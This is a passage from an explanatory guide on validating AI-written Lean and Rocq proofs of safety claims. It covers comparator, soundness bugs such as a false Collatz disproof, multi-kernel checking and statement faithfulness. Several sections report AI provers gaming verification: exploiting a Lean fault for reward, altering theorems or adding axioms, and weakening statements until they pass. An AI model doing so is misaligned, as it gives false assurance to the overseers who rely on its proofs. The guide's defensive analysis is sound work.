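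The developer's file repeats these lines and replaces `sorry` with the proof by induction. The team's settings list the theorem's name (`within_limit`) and the three standard axioms. The table shows what comparator would do with this solution and with some flawed ones.

| What the developer or the team did | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer proved the theorem with the same definitions | Accepted |
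| The developer left `sorry` in a lemma | Rejected, because `sorryAx` is not on the list of permitted axioms |
| The developer's theorem covers only requests of up to £50 | Rejected, because the statement differs |
| The developer's `step` refuses every request, so that the total is always 0 | Rejected, because a definition differs |
| The team's reference file sets a limit for one day, but the owner wanted one for any 24 hours | Accepted |

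The last row is the important limitation, because comparator assumes the reference file is correct and won't detect a mistake in it. For instance, by choosing `Nat`, the team has ruled out negative requests such as refunds. That is fine if the real gateway refuses them, but comparator can't check whether it does.

The reference file is also the natural place for the team's own version of the claim. If that version differs from the developer's, the solution must also contain a proof linking the two, and comparator checks everything together.

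Sometimes a team wants the developer to fill in part of the statement. It might leave the limit blank and ask for a number that the total never exceeds, together with a proof. The developer could answer £1 million with a valid proof, and comparator would accept it even though the answer is useless. The tool's documentation therefore requires a further reviewer, possibly a person, for any challenge with a blank definition.

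Other tools make similar comparisons. *SafeVerify* checks submitted Lean code against a reference specification. *LLM2Cert* (2026) is a system in which language models write proofs. It stores a hash of the theorem, a short fingerprint that changes if the theorem does, and rejects any proof that changes the hash.

Passing comparator is strong evidence, but some people in this area expect comparator to fail publicly at least once. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and withstands at least 48 hours of scrutiny from experienced Lean users. The flaw could be in the statement or in Lean itself.

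### External checkers and lake check

Nanoda is an external checker. When it is switched on, comparator accepts a bad proof only if both kernels accept it, provided the rest of comparator works.

Since version 4.35.0 in October 2026, Lean has included a simpler way to check a proof with several kernels, the command `lake check`, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The command exports a project and re-checks it in a sandbox with leanchecker, the official kernel without the software that normally surrounds it. Adding `--paranoid` runs four more kernels, two of which come with proofs about their own correctness. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, where the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

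A disagreement between kernels would be a valuable finding, and de Moura asks users to report any. Agreement is harder to interpret, since kernels can share a mistake, as the students' anti-missile programs did. De Moura also warns that the present method doesn't scale to the largest projects people are now proposing, which run to a billion lines or more.

`lake check` re-checks whatever theorems a project contains. It has no reference file, so the team can't use it to check whether the developer proved the right theorem. For the gateway, the team could use `lake check --paranoid` to test the proof against several kernels, and use comparator to test whether it is a proof of `within_limit`.

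### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In a post on 12 November, Buzzard responded to the idea that such code settles whether a paper is right. He proposed four questions to ask about any Lean project, particularly one written by an AI, and noted that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet answered all four.

The website Artificial Wasteland asked the same questions about 26 Lean files that support claims on its own pages. The table lists the results beside the steps that help answer each question.

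| Question | Steps that help to answer it | Result for the 26 files |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the claim in words? | People read the statement; comparator then holds the developer to it | 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved |
| Does the code compile? | Rebuilding in a sandbox with pinned versions; replaying the compiled proof | 2 files no longer compiled under the newest Lean |
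| Does the proof use only the stated axioms? | Searching for placeholders; listing the axioms | 8 theorems used a standard axiom that the site had not mentioned |
| Does a second kernel agree? | External checkers; `lake check --paranoid` | 6 kernels accepted all 26 files |

This was a small site checking its own work, and it has since corrected the errors. Still, the most common problem was overstated descriptions, which are what software is worst at finding. Half of the 26 results had one, even though every kernel gave the same verdict on every file.

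### Checking proofs in Rocq

Lean has the best-documented procedure, but if a developer uses another tool, the team may have to trust more software. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that writes proofs about real-time scheduling in one such tool, Rocq. The proofs concern whether a computer that controls, say, a vehicle will always finish its tasks on time. The system proved 17 of the 24 theorems in its main test.

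Because an agent might cheat by changing the theorem or adding an axiom, Liu and colleagues audit each proof in three steps.

1. Rocq must compile the file without errors or unfinished goals.
2. The proof may contain only commands that advance the argument or ask for information. Commands that declare axioms, change definitions or alter settings are forbidden.
3. Nothing outside the proof may differ from a copy that the system saved before the agent started, except for imports from two approved libraries at the top of the file.

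The third step does the same job as comparator's reference file, but the audit examines the commands in the source text, whereas comparator examines the exported proof. The commands are only instructions for constructing a proof, so the team has to trust the software that turns them into one. Liu and colleagues list the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean: the kernel, the compiler, the permitted proof commands, the approved libraries, the plug-in that reads the source text, and the audit script. They acknowledge that nobody has formally verified the audit script, and a bug in it could let a bad proof through even if Rocq's kernel is perfect.

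The audit is also deliberately strict, so it may reject a valid proof over a harmless command. For a safety claim, this is usually better than accepting an invalid proof, since the developer can rewrite a rejected proof and submit it again.

### Certificates from SAT solvers

If a SAT solver finds a total and a request that together break the gateway's limit, anyone can confirm this by adding the two. If the solver reports that no such pair exists, there is no example to check, and SAT solvers are complicated programs that can have bugs.

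The LRAT format lets a program check a solver's answer that a formula has no solution. Suppose a formula requires "x or y", "x or not y", and "not x" to all be true. An LRAT certificate would first add the line "x" and cite the first two requirements as the reason. To check this line, the checker sets x to false. The first requirement then forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is impossible, so x must be true. The next line cites this result and the third requirement, which contradict each other, so the formula has no solution. Real certificates can have millions of lines, but the checker only follows the citations and never has to search.

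In *The Small Davenport Constant of the Heisenberg Group of Order 343*, Volkmann (2026) used LRAT certificates to settle a question in algebra, with a great deal of help from AI models. Part of the proof split the problem into thirty formulas, and a solver reported that none had a solution. A small separate program checked a certificate for each formula, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the solver.

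The result depends on whether the thirty formulas represent the original problem. The search had added millions of constraints to rule out cases, and one wrong constraint could have removed a real solution. Volkmann used separately written software to re-check all 9,920,815 initial constraints and the 27,207 that the search added later. An audit also covered the code that produced the formulas, but AI tools helped write the audit and no outside person reviewed it. A validation team with an LRAT certificate for a safety claim would also have to establish that the formula describes the system.

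### Dafny, where the solver is trusted

Dafny is a programming language in which developers write a program together with its specification. Its verifier translates both into logical formulas and sends them to an SMT solver, usually Z3. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, Dafny accepts the program. Dafny does not normally output a separate proof that another program could check.

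The validation team can run Dafny again, but this repeats the developer's check with the same solver. The team has to trust Z3, which is far larger than a proof assistant's kernel, and the software that translates the program into formulas. A second solver would protect against some bugs in Z3 but not against a faulty translation, because both solvers would receive the same wrong formulas. Dafny is often much less work for the developer than Lean. Whether that justifies trusting more software depends on how much is at stake.

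### French rules for certifying Coq proofs

Security evaluators had to judge other people's formal proofs before AI models began writing proofs. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, developers can support an evaluation with formal proofs. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria drew up rules for proofs in Coq, now called Rocq. *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020) explains that they wanted to make the proofs easier to read and evaluate, and to tell developers and evaluators what ANSSI expected.

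ANSSI and Inria's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021) covers much the same matters as the Lean procedure. It has requirements on accounting for the version of Coq, on which Coq features developers may use, and on coqchk, a separate program that re-checks compiled proofs, as lean4checker does for Lean. Another chapter gives developers recommendations, starting with axioms and hypotheses.

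A team could apply the requirements on versions, coqchk and restricted features unchanged to AI-written files, because they concern the files and the tools. The recommendations to developers depend more on a human author, because they work best if the person who chose an axiom or a hypothesis can explain it and wants the evaluator to understand it. When an AI model has written the proof, there may be no such person. The validation team can still ask the developer's staff to justify every assumption in their own words, and an assumption that none of them can explain is a reason to withhold approval.

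## Can the checker itself be trusted?

A validation team that has followed every step so far still depends on a program to check the proof. The program's developers make mistakes, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them.

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such proof makes every statement provable, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can then prove that the gateway never approves more than £100, whatever the gateway's code does.

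### What the team still trusts

After Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, the trusted base (everything that must still work correctly) has four layers:

- the logic, whose rules must not lead to a contradiction;
- the kernel's code, which must apply those rules correctly;
- the compiler, which turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the runtime, the supporting code that handles memory, text and large numbers while the kernel runs;
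- the hardware.

The logic is the least worrying of these. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro established that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with a standard set theory, ZFC, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, meaning that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. These cardinals are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) goes further, proving that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that set theory. This result covers the gateway theorem, which is about finite lists of whole numbers. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Gödel proved that a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency.

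A runtime bug has already made Lean mark a nonsensical proof as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue ticks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel. The company found it while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

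The runtime can also undermine a program that has been proved correct. *who watches the watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always gives back the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent fed it machine-generated input more than 105 million times. The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker stall the program through a part with no specification, and the other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

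Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, that formal proofs had not protected against the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. The affected processors behaved differently from the models people had used to reason about them. These flaws leaked secrets, which doesn't make a proof checker accept false proofs. A validation team is more likely to encounter a random memory error, which it can deal with by running the check again on another machine.

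### The de Bruijn criterion

That leaves the kernel's code. The de Bruijn criterion limits how much of it anyone has to trust. Under it, a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath project for checking mathematics by computer in the 1960s. People can read a small program in full, and if they still distrust it, they can write another and compare the results.

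Lean can export every definition and proof in a project to a plain file, so separate programs can check them. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, the main external checker, in the programming language Rust. Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. But *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's page on Reservoir, says lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it from the official kernel and it probably shares some of the same bugs.

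### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception in nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It had no `sorry` or suspicious axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did the copy of nanoda used to check it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers pushed a fix one hour later.

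Two unrelated mistakes made this possible. Lean's kernel failed to check one component of certain complicated data-type definitions. Nanoda checked that component, but it didn't verify a name that appears in another kind of expression. The false proof put an expression of that kind, which nanoda wrongly accepted, in the component that Lean's kernel didn't check.

The copy of nanoda that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and its developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug.

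Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, as its project page gave reason to expect. The bug also worked with comparator, according to the release notes for the version that fixed it, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). The notes urge anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

Ordinary proof-writing could not have triggered the Lean bug, because the part of Lean that translates a user's text into formal expressions checks the component that the kernel missed. To bypass that check, an author has to include a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel. The bug was therefore almost irrelevant to a mathematician checking their own work, but a determined author could have used it to prove anything. This is why the distinction between honest and malicious proofs matters so much to a validation team.

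The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) demonstrated this with a proof that 0 = 1. Lean reported no axioms for the proof, and a replay with leanchecker also accepted it. The advisory lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected, so attackers could have used the bug long before the Collatz proof appeared. Brossard warned that anyone who had used Lean proofs as evidence for a safety or security certificate could not rely on them until they had re-checked them with a repaired kernel. The advisory stated on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, but de Moura had announced patched releases the day before.

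The Collatz claim was also unusually easy to doubt. A disproof would be sensational, so people examined it closely and found the bug within three days. A false proof that a gateway respects its spending limit would look much like a true one, and most readers would already expect the claim to be right.

### The bug hunt

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another soundness bug besides the Collatz bug. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release six days before Lean 4.32.2 fixed it. The bug didn't affect comparator, because an attack had to run in the same process as the kernel, where an attacker already had cruder ways to cheat.

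After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more mistakes, which led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, grades the mistakes by severity. Three were soundness bugs, one was possibly a soundness bug, and two were not known to let anyone prove anything false. Only one of the six could have let a false proof past comparator, and only if the team had not switched on an external checker.

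De Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt, on 24 August. The first had already reported that the developers had added the Collatz exploit to a public set of tests, made the kernel check more of its own assumptions, and switched nanoda on by default in the online version of comparator. "This is going to keep happening," Brossard quotes de Moura as saying, because AI models are so good at exploiting kernel bugs.

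Other proof assistants have had the same trouble. In early 2026, researchers using Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) records another, reported on 24 August. Rocq lets an author switch off a particular consistency check inside one section of a project. The kernel kept skipping the check after the section ended, but Rocq's status command reported that the check was on, so a team relying on that command would have had no warning.

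The public set of tests is part of the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject. In late November it had 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. Nine accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, but the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. This is reassuring about known mistakes but less so about new ones, because most of the tests check for mistakes somebody has already thought of.

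### Would an AI use a soundness bug unasked?

People found these bugs by looking for them. A validation team worries that an AI model given a hard theorem to prove might also look for a soundness bug, because that is easier than finding a proof. Kevin Buzzard, writing for the Xena Project, describes sceptics who conclude from this possibility that we learn very little from verification in Lean.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the worry theoretical. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

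At least one report seems to contradict him. DeepSeek's researchers reported that their model was exploiting a fault in Lean, though nobody had asked it to cheat. The same fault was behind the 19 proofs that Vamshi and Yang later rejected. In May 2025, Rute's *A better Lean checker* already cited "the DeepSeek case" as a subtle example of tricking Lean.

Whether it refutes Breitner depends on what he meant by bugs in Lean. The fault was in the software around the kernel, and listing the axioms exposed every bad proof. The model had also probably stumbled on a pattern that earned rewards in training, rather than studied the kernel's source code for a weakness. Nobody seems to have reported an AI studying the code for that purpose unasked. The Collatz proof doesn't settle whether one has, since de Moura records only that Kumar produced it with AI assistance.

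It makes little difference to a validation team whether a model plans a false proof or stumbles on a trick that produces one. The DeepSeek case shows that models can find and use weaknesses nobody pointed out to them, and the summer's bug hunt shows that current models can find weaknesses in kernels when asked. It would be rash to assume that no model will ever find and use a kernel weakness without being asked.

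### Does a second checker help?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the Collatz case reflected badly on external checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, nanoda had missed the error too. He compared storing enormous proofs so that a second program can check them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

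Paulson prefers a design that goes back to Robin Milner in the 1970s. Only a few functions in a protected part of the proof assistant, the kernel, can create a theorem, so the program doesn't need to store the proof. The kernels of Isabelle and its relatives also do less than Lean's. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new types of data, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle constructs such definitions from more basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares mainly about soundness. He considers Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness, even better.

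De Moura's first postmortem came out two days after Paulson's post. It doesn't mention Paulson, but it contains two replies to him. De Moura writes that the Collatz proof needed different bugs in two programs, so the second checker did make deception harder. He also writes that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that the bug hunt found in Lean's kernel.

Paulson's observation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Breitner recalls that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. If hardly anyone was submitting false proofs that fooled the kernel, external checkers would have caught little or nothing, however good they were.

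De Moura's first reply is correct, but it matters less against attackers than against accidents. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely fail on the same honest proof, but an attacker can combine one bug from each in a single proof, as the Collatz case shows. The attack works only if both programs have an unfixed bug at the same time. If, for illustration, each checker had a bug that attackers could find on one day in ten, and those days were unrelated, both would be vulnerable on one day in a hundred. A team that runs last month's nanoda loses much of this protection, because it stays vulnerable after the developers have fixed the bug.

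His second reply is better evidence, though it covers fewer cases than "all of them" suggests. Nanoda's verdict mattered most for the single bug that could have got past comparator. That case is close to the instance Paulson had never heard of, but a bug hunter produced it, while Paulson was presumably thinking of a false proof that somebody had put forward as real.

Stored proofs have another advantage, which Paulson's comparison leaves out. An external checker only has to read a file, whereas with Milner's design a second team normally has to re-run the developer's proof scripts, which means running the developer's code. This difference matters a good deal when the proof's author is an AI model that nobody has reason to trust.

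Paulson is surely right that a kernel with fewer rules has fewer places for bugs, and he admits that even Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL Light or HOL4. That is a reason for a developer to choose a tool with a small kernel at the start of a project, but a validation team usually receives a proof in whatever tool the developer chose. If that tool was Lean, running a current version of nanoda takes little effort and would have stopped every soundness bug described here that could get past comparator.

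### Checkers with proofs of their own

The developers could keep fixing bugs one at a time, but they would never know whether they had found the last one. Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

Carneiro had been working toward this with lean4lean for years, but the proof did not yet cover the data-type definitions involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura notes that anyone finishing that part of the proof would have run into the bug. Breitner didn't want to wait, so on 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a simpler logic of sets. This would have guaranteed each individual result without proving anything about the checker in general. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra work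 made it so slow that he gave it up.

Breitner's next attempt, con-leche, is a kernel written in Lean, with a proof in Lean that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision. The proof works by translating Lean into set theory.

1. Every expression that con-leche accepts stands for a set.
2. A theorem also stands for a set, and a proof of the theorem stands for a member of it.
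3. `False` stands for the empty set.
4. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`.

Most of the work is in the first two steps, which have to hold for every rule that con-leche applies. As de Moura puts it, the result eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel as a class. It doesn't make checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

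The proof covers only what con-leche accepts. A checker that refused everything would also be consistent, and con-leche declines some valid proofs because it doesn't support all of Lean's features. In the Arena, it accepted 144 of the 150 valid proofs and declined the other six.

Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where Trail of Bits found its bug. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. If a fault in Lean's runtime made con-leche accept a false proof, con-ron would probably reject it, since Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same fault.

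Anyone who uses the pair still makes several assumptions:

- The set theory behind the proof is consistent.
- The official Lean kernel was right to accept the proofs about con-leche and con-ron.
- Aeneas represents the Rust program correctly in Lean.
- The two compilers and runtimes do not fail in the same way, and the hardware works.

The second assumption is partly circular because it relies on the official kernel, whose bugs prompted all this work. To exploit this, Claude's consistency proof would have had to contain a hidden attack on the official kernel, and a team that suspects one can check the proof with nanoda. The Arena already uses an export of con-leche as a test, and nanoda is among the checkers that accept it.

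Con-leche and con-ron use the same algorithm, so a team shouldn't count them as two independent checks of the logic. They are independent mainly in how that algorithm gets turned into a running program. A team that wants a separate implementation of Lean's rules still needs a checker like nanoda.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Soon after the new checkers appeared, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero and has many consequences for prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). No referee could read that in a reasonable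 time, so confidence in the proof depended at first on the checkers.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published results from several checkers the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ran the checks with Claude Code.

| Checker | Relation to the official kernel | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel, run separately | Accepted all 175,187 files of the project |
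| nanoda | Separately written in Rust | Accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | A version of the official kernel in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche, newest version | Written in Lean, with a consistency proof | Accepted 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other entries in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
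| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The same design, in older versions | Declined, because they did not support one data type in the proof |

In the last row, the checker declined to check the proof and reached no verdict, so the result is not evidence against the proof. The checker lacked support for a data type that the newer con-leche supported. If a validation team's report records only "passed" or "did not pass", a limitation of the checker will look like a flaw in the proof.

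The next day, the maintainers of Lean's library certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and all had produced the same export file, which makes a hardware error on any one machine very unlikely. The official kernel, con-ron, and several independent checkers in other programming languages had also checked the export. All these programs read the proof as a plain file, so any code hidden in the 17 million lines could not interfere with them.

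The statement describes con-leche and con-ron as having a proof, relative to set theory, that they "cannot accept a false proof". That is true of the algorithm, but De Moura warns that con-leche "is not bulletproof" because of possible bugs in the compiler and runtime. Using different checkers largely addresses this concern here. Sutherland compiled the project with Lean 4.33.1, which contains the text-handling bug, but nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, and the con-leche that accepted the proof ran on a later version of Lean.

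To get a false proof past all these checks, an author would have needed a bug in the official kernel that worked together with a bug in nanoda. The author would also have had to get the proof past con-leche and con-ron, either through two different compilers or through a mistake in their consistency proof. The Collatz proof had to pass only two checkers, one of which was out of date.

Few safety claims will attract dozens of volunteers within a day, but most won't need them. The 17-million-line proof took so much effort mainly because of its size, and even then the fastest check took under four minutes and about 50 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary laptop could check the payment gateway's proof in a few seconds. A validation team can therefore run several checkers on almost any safety proof it receives.

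Sutherland also published the exported file, 7.7 gigabytes compressed, with a hash that lets anyone check that their copy matches. A validation team should keep the export of every proof it approves. If somebody later announces a soundness bug, the team can recheck the proof with repaired tools without asking the developer for anything.

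## Does the formal statement say what the developer claimed?

Several kernels can accept the proof of the gateway's theorem while the gateway still lets an agent spend too much. The kernels check a theorem written in Lean, but the firm's owner relies on a sentence in English, so somebody has to decide whether the two mean the same thing.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, divide every check into three parts.

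- The claim is what the author asserts in ordinary words. For the gateway, it is that a day's payments never exceed £100.
- The artefact is what the software receives. For the gateway, it is the theorem `within_limit` and its proof.
- The verdict is what the software reports, for example that Lean accepts the proof.

A proof checker provides strong evidence that its verdict on the formal artefact is correct, but no evidence that the artefact states what the developer claimed, because it receives only the artefact. If the developer formalises the wrong sentence, the verdict is still correct for that sentence but does not apply to the original claim.

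Somebody can also misstate the result when announcing it. Suppose the developer proves that t ≤ 100 and the sales brochure promises that a hijacked agent "can never cost you more than £100". The theorem may match the developer's technical claim exactly, but the brochure, which customers rely on, leaves out the words "in a day".

Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it has the same objects, conditions and conclusion as the claim, including the same numbers and the same order of "for every" and "there is". Every object that the claim mentions must also exist. An artefact is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A validation team needs only a statement-faithful artefact to find out whether a safety claim is true. Argument-faithfulness also matters if engineers will reuse the written reasoning, for instance to justify the gateway's next version.

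Researchers have not agreed on a precise test of faithfulness. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that any formalisation depends on a vocabulary, the intended meanings of its terms, and a background theory. For example, the owner cannot interpret the formula t ≤ 100 without knowing that t is the total approved since midnight, in pounds. The team should write these meanings next to the theorem and judge the two together.

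### A valid proof that shows nothing about spending

Suppose the gateway's developer thinks in terms of the money left in the day's budget. That amount is 100 − t, and it should never fall below zero. The developer writes:

```
theorem budget_left (requests : List Nat) :
    100 - total requests ≥ 0 := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this at once. But `Nat` contains no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero. If the agent has spent £250, Lean evaluates 100 − 250 as 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The theorem therefore holds for every value of t, even if the gateway approves every request. This makes it vacuous, meaning that it is true however the system behaves.

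The correct statement is t ≤ 100. In ordinary arithmetic the two inequalities are equivalent, so a reader who knows mathematics but not Lean could easily approve the wrong one.

A theorem can also be vacuous because nothing satisfies its conditions. If the developer proves that every request below £0 leaves the total unchanged, Lean will accept the proof whatever the gateway does, since no member of `Nat` is below 0.

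Default values can also make the formal statement differ from the developer's claim. Lean's functions must return something for every input, even where mathematicians would call the answer undefined. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Its counterpart `sSup` returns the largest member, or 0 if the set has no upper limit. Suppose a developer defines an agent's worst-case loss as the `sSup` of all the losses it could cause. If those losses have no limit, the worst case comes out as £0, and Lean will accept a proof that it is at most £100.

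Other mistakes make a statement false. Kevin Buzzard's example, written for the Xena Project, is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and no valid proof can exist.

Somebody will probably notice a false statement like this when every attempt to prove it fails. A vacuous one is easy to prove, so nothing draws attention to it. According to Bastounis and colleagues, an AI used for this work usually revises its translation in a loop until Lean accepts it. If the AI is allowed to revise the statement as well as the proof, the loop will discard statements that are too strong and keep ones that are too weak.

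A proof can sometimes be evidence that its statement is correct. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is plausible, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. This reasoning is much weaker for a spending limit, where a mistake can easily make the theorem trivial to prove.

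### Lean code without the headline theorem

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 included 290 theorems with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of them, or 13%, does not state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company decided to publish before some of the formalisations were finished.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code that compiled could easily think a computer had checked the conjecture.

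The 13% figure is not an error rate for AI translation, because in these cases nobody claimed to have translated the main theorem. It also doesn't show that the other 252 statements are faithful. A validation team would catch this kind of mismatch with comparator, because the team's reference file would contain the theorem it had asked for.

The Navier–Stokes result shows how a theorem can differ from its reputation. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository for the Lean proof, the code proves that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This matches option C in the official description of the million-dollar prize problem.

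Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists had been thinking about fluids with no external force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that the prize problem was settled but the most important problem was not. Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without an external force. OpenAI met the official wording, but someone who heard that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" might believe something much stronger. A safety claim can similarly satisfy the wording of a contract or regulation without giving the protection its drafters had in mind.

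### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and as Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared them and found two places where the Lean code does not follow the paper.

The clearer mismatch is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an equation NΦ = F, where F is a known function that repeats in two directions, N takes a derivative along a fixed line, and Φ is the unknown solution. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m reach. The two versions bound the solution as follows, where C and K are constants that may depend on m:

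- Paper: ‖Φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖Φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To control the solution, the Lean version needs a bound on one more derivative of F. It is therefore weaker than the paper's version.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves of different frequencies k.

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
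2. Solving for Φ costs one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives costs another m. This leaves 1/|k|³.
3. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite for any power above 2, so the power 3 is enough.

The Lean proof uses the power 4, which also gives a finite sum but needs one more derivative of F. This difference doesn't indicate an error in either version.

The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean code uses a different argument to reach a different bound, which contains an extra quantity that measures how sharply the velocity changes. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

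Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code proves the formal theorem. They object to treating the Lean check as a check of the paper, but do not claim that the written proof is wrong. If the paper's argument for Lemma 8.6 contained a mistake, Lean would not have exposed it, because the code proves a different bound.

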